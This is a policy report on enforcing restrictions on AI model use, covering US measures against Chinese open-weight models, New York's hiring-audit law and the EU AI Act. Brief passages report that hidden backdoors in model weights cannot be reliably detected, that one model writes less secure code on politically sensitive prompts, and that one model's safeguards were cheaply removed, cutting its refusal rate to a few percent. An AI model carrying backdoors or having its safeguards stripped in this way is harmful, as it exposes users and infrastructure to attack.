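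Identity checks take away anonymous access. Someone asking how to leave a violent partner, or a journalist's source who wants help with a document, may give up if the service requires a passport. The host also gets a list of names that it can leak or hand over. Checking everyone who opens a chatbot account would cause these problems, most of which the new US rule on chips avoids because it concerns large corporate customers.

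### Audits, whistleblowers and evidence from other cases

An authority can use less intrusive methods with businesses. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party began to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed their written answers and internal evaluations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

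The investigation took seven months, and its report still describes much of the use of Chinese models as hard to track, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. The investigation dealt with large firms that had not broken any ban by using the models. A company that risks a fine will be less forthcoming, although lying to investigators exposes it to more serious penalties.

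Regular audits can still raise the detection probability, p, considerably. If an authority inspects a quarter of the firms in an industry each year and finds 95% of the violations at those firms, p is about 24%. That would deter the firm in the earlier example, for which p had to exceed 20%. Authorities could not realistically inspect private homes in a comparable way.

Whistleblowers can help between audits. An engineer usually knows which model their company's product runs on, and a reward may persuade them to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so the authority has to verify it, which it can do by sending a request to one company. Someone who uses a model alone at home has no colleagues who could report it.

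Police may also come across a model while they investigate something else. If they lawfully seize a laptop in a fraud case, they can compare any model on it with known ones, although they may need another warrant if the first doesn't cover this search. This doesn't intrude on the general public's privacy. It catches hardly anyone who uses a banned model harmlessly, so p for such users stays close to zero.

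### Enforcing the provider's own licence

Providers can also set rules for users through the licences on their models. In theory, this would let a provider sue someone who uses an open-weight model for a forbidden purpose, but most models come with no such restriction. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face and found that 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses.

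Where a policy exists, a court may not enforce it. Chae and colleagues identify several weaknesses:

- US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without the user having agreed to them or had clear notice of them.
- 61.4% of the models have permissive open-source licences. Those such as Apache 2.0 grant broad rights to use the model for any purpose, which conflicts with a separate list of forbidden purposes.
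- Copyright normally requires a human author, and weights come out of an automated training process. If nobody owns copyright in them, a provider can't sue for infringement when someone ignores the licence.

The provider also has to discover the breach, and it has even fewer means of doing so than a government because it has no power to search anyone's computer. Nikolić and colleagues cite reports that someone used Meta's Llama 3.1 for military operations in violation of its licence, but the press revealed that case.

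Chae and colleagues want standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models. These could settle what users have agreed to, but they wouldn't help a provider find violators. A foreign provider would also have little reason to sue customers for breaking another government's ban. But the House report mentions that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which providers have a commercial interest in enforcing.

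## US efforts to stop the use of Chinese AI models

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model about as capable as OpenAI's o1. Nine days later Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which would ban imports of Chinese AI. Congress has not passed it. Since then, officials in Washington have paid less attention to people who download Chinese models and more to the agencies and companies that use them.

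### Hawley's import ban

The ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law and would cover AI "technology or intellectual property developed or produced in the People's Republic of China". The criminal penalties, which come from export-control law, are a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* pointed out that someone who merely downloads a model could face them.

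The bill also includes a fine of up to $100 million for companies, which applies to research ties with China rather than imports. Americans could not intentionally do AI research with a Chinese company or university, or pass research information directly to or from one. Individuals could be fined up to $1 million, and offenders would also lose their federal contracts and grants. These rules could apply to some users of Chinese models. For example, a company is arguably doing research with a Chinese company if it adapts Alibaba's Qwen together with Alibaba's engineers, but probably not if it adapts the model alone.

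To convict an importer, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person acted "willfully", which in US criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was illegal. A student who downloaded Qwen without having heard of the ban would therefore commit no crime, but could still owe a civil penalty, because the bill does not require willfulness for those. Export-control law caps the civil penalty at $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the limit for a free download would be $300,000.

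A $300,000 fine could deter people from using Chinese models even if the government rarely imposed it. Suppose a Chinese model saves someone a $240 annual subscription. The fine outweighs the saving if the chance of paying it exceeds 240 / 300,000 = 0.08% a year. Among 100,000 such people, the government would need about 80 successful cases a year. But most people don't have $300,000. If a typical defendant can pay $20,000, the government would need a 1.2% chance, or 1,200 cases a year. Even 80 would be difficult, because a private copy leaves few records. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) describes the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would monitor compliance as "threadbare".

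The bill does not define "importation", so it is unclear whether a download counts. Its definition of technology includes software, and export-control law already treats sending a file abroad as an export, which supports 404 Media's reading. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the US trade commission could not block digital files from abroad, because the "articles" in the relevant tariff law are physical things. Hawley's bill does not use the word "articles", so a court would probably count a download. The Commerce Department could also settle the question in the regulations the bill requires it to write.

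Even then, the bill would ban only bringing a model into the country, not possessing or running one. Someone who downloaded Qwen before the ban began could apparently keep using it, and so could a neighbour who copied the file later.

The bill defines AI extremely broadly. Gupta and Reddie note that the definition includes search engines, weather forecasts and, read literally, all software. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, which programmers worldwide use to build AI systems. A bank that updates PyTorch might therefore import Chinese AI technology without knowing it.

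In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, Hawley's office presented the bill as a way to cut China off from American ingenuity. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no sponsor besides Hawley, no amendments and no step beyond referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then.

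### Plans that officials abandoned

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that the administration considered in 2025:

- putting several Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of foreign organisations subject to special trade restrictions;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
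- issuing an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using Commerce's powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of them have since left the government, and Axios reported renewed interest in a ban after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a powerful new version of its Kimi model in 2026.

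The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, not what they may receive from it, although Axios reported that a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The developer Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its models. A designation may deter large companies from using a developer's models, but it does little to stop individual programmers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October 2026, the government had not used the list against developers accused of distilling American models.

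The order on hosting would have worked through intermediaries. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden backdoor, because nobody has a reliable way to find one among billions of parameters. A cautious host would have dropped Chinese models. Some of its customers would then have installed the same models on their own servers, where the host couldn't monitor them. Others might have gone to the developers' own services in China, which would have given those developers data they don't get from an American host.

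The Commerce Department has used its supply-chain powers against software before. In June 2024 it banned sales of antivirus programs by the Russian company Kaspersky and later cut off their updates, but it said that people who kept using the programs would face no penalty. Penalties were hardly necessary, because an antivirus program soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded language model keeps working just as well without them, so the same method would reduce the use of Qwen much more slowly.

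### What is in force for government agencies

Governments have restricted Chinese AI models most on their own computers. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and the defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove it from its systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order for federal civilian agencies on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, although they can request exceptions. The order does not apply to national security systems.

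The order also covers products that other companies developed "using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency may have to find DeepSeek inside software sold under an American name. It can ask the seller, but the seller may not know either. Federal contract rules adopted in 2023 require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their products contain anything such an order bans, but expressly do not require an audit. A careless supplier can therefore comply with the rules and still deliver a DeepSeek model.

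The legal basis is a 2018 law on risks in federal supply chains. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to an earlier DHS directive against Kaspersky. A council of several agencies investigates a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. China's foreign and commerce ministries protested against the DeepSeek order. Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" if American actions substantively harmed China's interests.

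### What three companies told Congress

No federal law stops an ordinary American company from running a Chinese model, but the House inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere made doing so politically uncomfortable. The inquiry also produced unusually detailed information about such use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere first and added DoorDash in July.

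Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an investigator who looked only for payments to China would have missed their use of these models.

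Anysphere used a Chinese model inside a product sold under its own name. Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, is built on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only because an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor customers who didn't know they were using a Moonshot model could hardly have obeyed a ban on Moonshot's models.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking in the first 20 pages of the House committees' 50-page report. The committees called the three companies illustrative examples.

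### An advisory, a disclosure plan and twelve recommendations

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory about Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies assessed that six leading developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The advisory is not binding, but measures against the developers themselves have gone further. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how the new Commerce rule on renting chips and American laboratories' defences against distillation are closing off methods those developers had relied on.

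In November, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing requiring companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post carried under the title *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration. Airbnb responded that its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models and that it uses only a few Chinese ones.

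A duty to disclose intrudes little on privacy, because the company reveals only the model's name. But the duty works only if the company knows which model it uses and somebody catches companies that don't disclose. Airbnb would probably comply, since its use is already public and a false statement would embarrass it. A small, little-known firm has less to lose by staying silent, but it also has less reason to fear embarrassment if it discloses.

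The committees' report appeared on 20 November with 12 recommendations. Smalley and Bot Mutiny mention several, including a federal initiative to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Two would restrict users directly. One would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and the other from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Businesses outside these areas, such as a restaurant chain without government contracts, could apparently keep using Qwen.

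Limiting the ban to these users makes it much easier to enforce, because many contractors and infrastructure operators already expect inspections. If the ban covers only contract work for the government, a contractor may still use Qwen for other customers but must keep that work separate. A ban on the whole company would be simpler to check but would restrict a lot of private business.

Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

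### The security and dependence case

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove because they are hard to trace.

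DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. That is far easier than sending engineers to climb radio towers. A company could still become more dependent over time if it adapts its software to one developer's models. The chairmen also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company can keep running a copy it already has, but it might fall behind competitors with newer models.

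The security argument includes several dangers. One is that Chinese developers might receive Americans' data, though the committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces this risk. Another is that the model's output might be unsafe. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics. Running the model in the United States does not prevent this, so the finding is a good reason to keep such models away from software that controls a power grid.

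The committees also point to the risk from attackers. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In late September and early October someone broke into several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. These cases show that publishing powerful weights is dangerous, but they give very little reason to stop Airbnb from answering guests with Qwen, because the attackers would still have their copies.

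Finally, the committees found Chinese military tenders that call for models from DeepSeek and other developers, and noted that some of the same model families run at major American companies. These findings suggest but do not prove close ties between the developers and the army, because an army and a delivery company can use the same model without sharing any information, just as they can use the same spreadsheet program.

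Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money. If he is right, voluntary guidance won't be enough for the most sensitive uses.

### Cost and competition

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and good. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the past year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth on the list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

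A ban would send some of these customers to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that these laboratories or their allies propose a ban to the administration every three to five months. The security concerns may still be valid, but the laboratories' interest in a ban is a reason to seek evidence from people who don't sell a rival product.

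Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected to the Hawley bill for a different reason. He told 404 Media that it attacked scientific exchange with China and threatened researchers and ordinary users with ruinous penalties. Gupta and Reddie note that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author. American laboratories that cannot use Chinese models may also find it harder to examine them for the dangers that worry Congress.

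In its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accepts part of the argument about cost by asking whether current policy forces Americans to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen want to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources. Some American alternatives already exist, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer. In the deterrence formula, better alternatives reduce b, the gain from breaking a rule. Even without a ban, they would also attract users whom no inspector could find.

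### Admitting any model that passes a safety test

A government could ignore nationality and allow any model that passes a safety test onto the market. Treating Qwen and Nemotron alike would rebut the charge that security is an excuse for protecting American companies. Evaluators would also have to look for the dangers themselves, such as hidden backdoors or the ability to help with attacks, instead of inferring them from the developer's country.

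Open weights make the test difficult to design. Bot Mutiny reports that removing most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. If evaluators test the model as published, it may pass and then become dangerous within days. If they test it without its safeguards, many capable open models could fail, including American ones. Each of the thousands of fine-tuned versions people produce might also need its own test.

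Someone also has to submit the model for testing. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from Americans who download them, so it may see no reason to pay for an American test. A host or a large business user could pay instead. If nobody did, lawmakers would have to decide whether an untested model counts as having failed.

The consequences of a failed test depend on how people access the model. A domestic host can withdraw it, which cuts off customers at once without anyone having to punish them. A company with its own copy would need notice and a deadline. Judging from DoorDash's estimate, six months might be reasonable for embedded systems, but it would be far too long if the test had found a backdoor in a hospital's software. After the deadline, the authority could inspect the company and fine it.

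A person with a private copy would probably notice no change. The government could make possession a crime, but it would then have to find the copies, which would reduce privacy in the ways described earlier. It could also follow the Kaspersky example, banning supply and leaving existing users alone. That would be sensible for a model that is merely unreliable. But if a model failed because it can write cyberattacks, the people who want it for that purpose would keep their copies, and other attackers could use a public list of failures to learn which model to look for.

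### The right to receive information

A ban on downloading Chinese models would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has held that this protection includes a right to receive information, even from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office had held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, under a law that required addressees to return a card if they wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda. The Court struck the law down because even this small burden would deter people from receiving the material. The decision would make it harder to defend a law that required people to register before downloading a Chinese model.

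A court would first have to decide whether model weights are speech, which depends partly on how it treats computer code. Weights produce text, but they also perform tasks, and the government may have more freedom to regulate what a program does than what it expresses. A ban based on a model's ability to hack power stations would be easier to defend than one based on its answers about Tiananmen Square.

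The Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling on TikTok helps the government somewhat. The justices unanimously upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores and hosts. They relied on the danger that China could collect data about 170 million American users. A Qwen model on Airbnb's American servers poses much less of that danger, and one on a disconnected laptop poses none. The TikTok law also penalised intermediaries, not people who watched videos.

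A disclosure duty raises another free speech question because it forces companies to say something. The federal appeals court in Washington has upheld labels showing which country meat comes from. The same court rejected a rule that made companies state on their websites that their products had not been found free of "conflict minerals", because the phrase implied moral guilt. A plain notice that Airbnb uses Qwen resembles the meat label, but courts would probably reject a required notice that it uses "Communist Party AI" for the same reason as the minerals rule.

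### The exemption for informational materials

Presidents often restrict foreign trade through the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, which lets them act without a new law after declaring an emergency. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict imports of information or "informational materials", and in 1994 it made clear that the format doesn't matter. The statute's examples include films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

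This exemption limits the president but not Congress, so it would not apply to Hawley's import ban, which Congress itself would impose. His bill uses IEEPA only for its separate ban on investments. Commerce's draft rules on Chinese models would have been more vulnerable to legal challenge, since the department's supply-chain powers rest largely on IEEPA. In 2020 two federal judges blocked the administration's attempt to use that law to ban new downloads of TikTok, partly because the app carries informational materials.

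It is unclear whether model weights qualify for the exemption. Users can download them like films, and the exemption's list of examples is not exhaustive, but unlike a film, a model can operate a computer. The Treasury's sanctions rules also exclude material that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights exist before anyone downloads them, whereas a foreign chatbot generates each answer after it receives the question. The exemption might therefore protect downloaded models better than hosted services, even though it is the hosted services that send users' data abroad.

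### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Governments have more freedom when they are only choosing what to buy, but a dispute with an American provider shows that this freedom has limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon confirmed the designation in early March.

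Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, a restriction that went well beyond the department's own purchases. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. The difference is large for a company such as Amazon, which sells services to the military and also offers Claude to thousands of private customers.

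Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked both the designation under one statute and the president's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude. Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute and scheduled a hearing for May. These preliminary rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

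Foreign companies can also challenge the Pentagon in court. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block its designation as a military company, and the Pentagon soon dropped the designation. DeepSeek might have less to gain from a lawsuit, because its models spread without any sales to the government.

Contractors can also comply with a ban on Claude much more easily than with one on DeepSeek. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so a contractor normally uses Claude through an account that it can cancel and an auditor can check. DeepSeek does publish its weights, so a contractor may be running the model without an account. The government's power over buyers therefore works best against providers like Anthropic, which a court could have reached anyway.

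## Duties on businesses that use AI in New York City and the European Union

New York City and the European Union regulate how private businesses use AI, including businesses that sell nothing to the government. New York's law covers only hiring and promotion, but the city has enforced it since July 2023, so there is evidence of how well it works. The EU's AI Act covers many more uses, but most of its duties for business users have not yet taken effect.

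### What New York employers must do

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores CVs. Most employers rent these tools from software companies, which the law does not bind. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that a city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an AI hiring tool in New York City must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires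 it to agree.

In the bias audit, the auditor calculates what share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group the tool selects, then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 complies by publishing that figure, though it may still lose a lawsuit under other laws.

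Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500). The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so the maximum total fine is hard to predict.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

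An outsider who finds no audit or notice can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong, a situation the paper's title calls "null compliance". The figures therefore don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some employers may not use such a tool at all, may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it, or may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. Others may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that they prefer to keep secret.

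The remaining explanation is that the employer uses a tool but has decided that the law doesn't cover it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A shop that gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. Another shop renting the same software doesn't need one if it gives the score 40% and the interview 60%. Nobody outside the shops can see these weights, and a manager can change them to avoid the law.

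Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. This is a mild form of displacement, and it helped applicants only if the company's human recruiters were fairer than its software.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Their lawyers' advice not to publish may have been sound, because a published ratio of 0.70 is evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more than the city's fine. In the deterrence formula, avoiding the cost of that suit is part of b, the gain from breaking the rule.

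The study's sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The main problem is that the number of employers the law covers is unknown, and better sampling would not have changed that.

### How the city looked for violations

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. Rejected job applicants are badly placed to complain because they rarely know whether software scored their application, let alone how much weight the score had.

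In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Other people may have tried to complain and failed. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

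The department also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations, but the gap is too large for differences of opinion to explain.

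According to Timko and Schmidt, the department took the 32 names from lists of companies known to have published audits. This makes the check look even weaker, because it covered only employers that had at least tried to comply and missed those that had posted nothing.

Lack of money and expertise explains part of this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then led the department, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach". But the city's technology office had offered technical help, and the Comptroller found that the department did not use it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

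Sources disagree on whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes a law that gives it no such power, whereas Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit treats such checks as allowed but rare. The Comptroller's reading seems better, at least for reviews of public documents, since the department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

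### What has changed since the audit

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for filing complaints, better tracking, help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools during investigations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread violations, but this is a weak defence because it has hardly looked for them.

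The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine has stressed enforcing existing laws in the city's AI strategy, but much of the activity WilmerHale describes concerns prices and subscriptions.

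New legislation has moved more slowly. A May 2026 bill would create an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 919*, 2026). The office could recommend enforcement but not impose fines. *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the Comptroller's recommendations as something the department might carry out.

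Other states regulate employers differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so an employer can't comply simply by publishing a bad audit result. From October 2027, Connecticut will require a detailed notice that includes the tool's trade name, but it won't require a bias audit. The trade name could help a regulator find other employers that use the same faulty product. Connecticut's law applies only if the tool is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which leaves employers much of the discretion they have in New York.

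### What the EU requires of business users

The AI Act defines a deployer as any person, company or public body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A freelance translator is a deployer when using a chatbot for a client, but not when using it to plan a holiday. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so a Paris bank can't avoid the Act by having a New York subsidiary run its credit-scoring software.

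The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that select job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in certain products. Under Article 26, a deployer of such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign trained people with real authority to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
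- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them;
- suspend use and alert the provider and the authorities if the system seems to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices for users as well as providers. An employer may not use AI to infer its staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to build a facial recognition database by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet.

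The postponed high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). With the maximum fines in Article 99, the timetable for business users is as follows:

| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
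| Disclosure of deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| New ban on using AI to make sexual deepfakes of real people or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Article 26 duties in fields such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 26 duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

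The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. A small firm with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined up to €1.2 million for breaking Article 26, about twice New York's maximum for one violation lasting a year. The fine for giving false information to an authority can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the EU AI Act's new duties begin, those duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without meeting those duties, although the bans in Article 5 would still apply.

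### May a firm keep running a model whose provider refuses to comply?

Suppose a delivery company in Lyon has downloaded an open-weight model from a foreign provider. The Act requires the provider to publish a summary of the model's training data and to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, but the provider has done neither. The European Commission can fine the provider and can require it to withdraw or recall the model.

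If the company only uses the model, for instance to translate delivery notes, it may generally keep doing so. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on their providers, and no article penalizes a business merely for using a model whose provider has broken them. Hacker and Holweg likewise conclude in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that most duties remain with the original provider when a business uses an unmodified model. A withdrawal order stops further supply. A recall order covers existing copies, but it also binds the provider, which cannot access a computer in Lyon.

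An authority that wanted the company to stop would need other grounds. If the company's own system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 lets national authorities demand corrective action from the "relevant operator", and the Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. The authority would have to show that the system is dangerous, because the provider's missing paperwork would not be enough.

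Public bodies face a stricter rule. Once the high-risk duties apply, public bodies may not use a high-risk system that the provider was required to register in the EU's database but did not. This comes close to a ban on using noncompliant systems, and officials can easily follow it by looking the system up.

Businesses may also struggle to comply with privacy law. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advised that a business deploying someone else's model should assess whether the provider trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. That assessment is difficult if the provider refuses to describe its training data.

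#### If the firm builds the model into a product

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds parts such as an interface to the model. If the Lyon company turns the model into a customer service chatbot and sells it to other delivery firms, it becomes the provider of that system. It must then, for example, design the chatbot so that customers know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't automatically become responsible for the foreign provider's missing training summary.

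Some developers try to avoid EU law by excluding Europe in their licences, as the Chinese company Tencent has done with several of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a system and puts that system on the EU market counts as the model's provider. It would then owe the training summary and copyright policy, even though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

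A company can become a system provider without selling anything, because the Act also covers systems that a company develops and puts into service for its own use. This has almost no consequences for a system that translates delivery notes. If the Lyon company built a tool to rank job applicants, however, it would have to meet the full duties of a high-risk provider from December 2027, including risk management and technical documentation. If a foreign model provider refused to share information about its model, the company might be unable to complete the documentation and have to choose another model.

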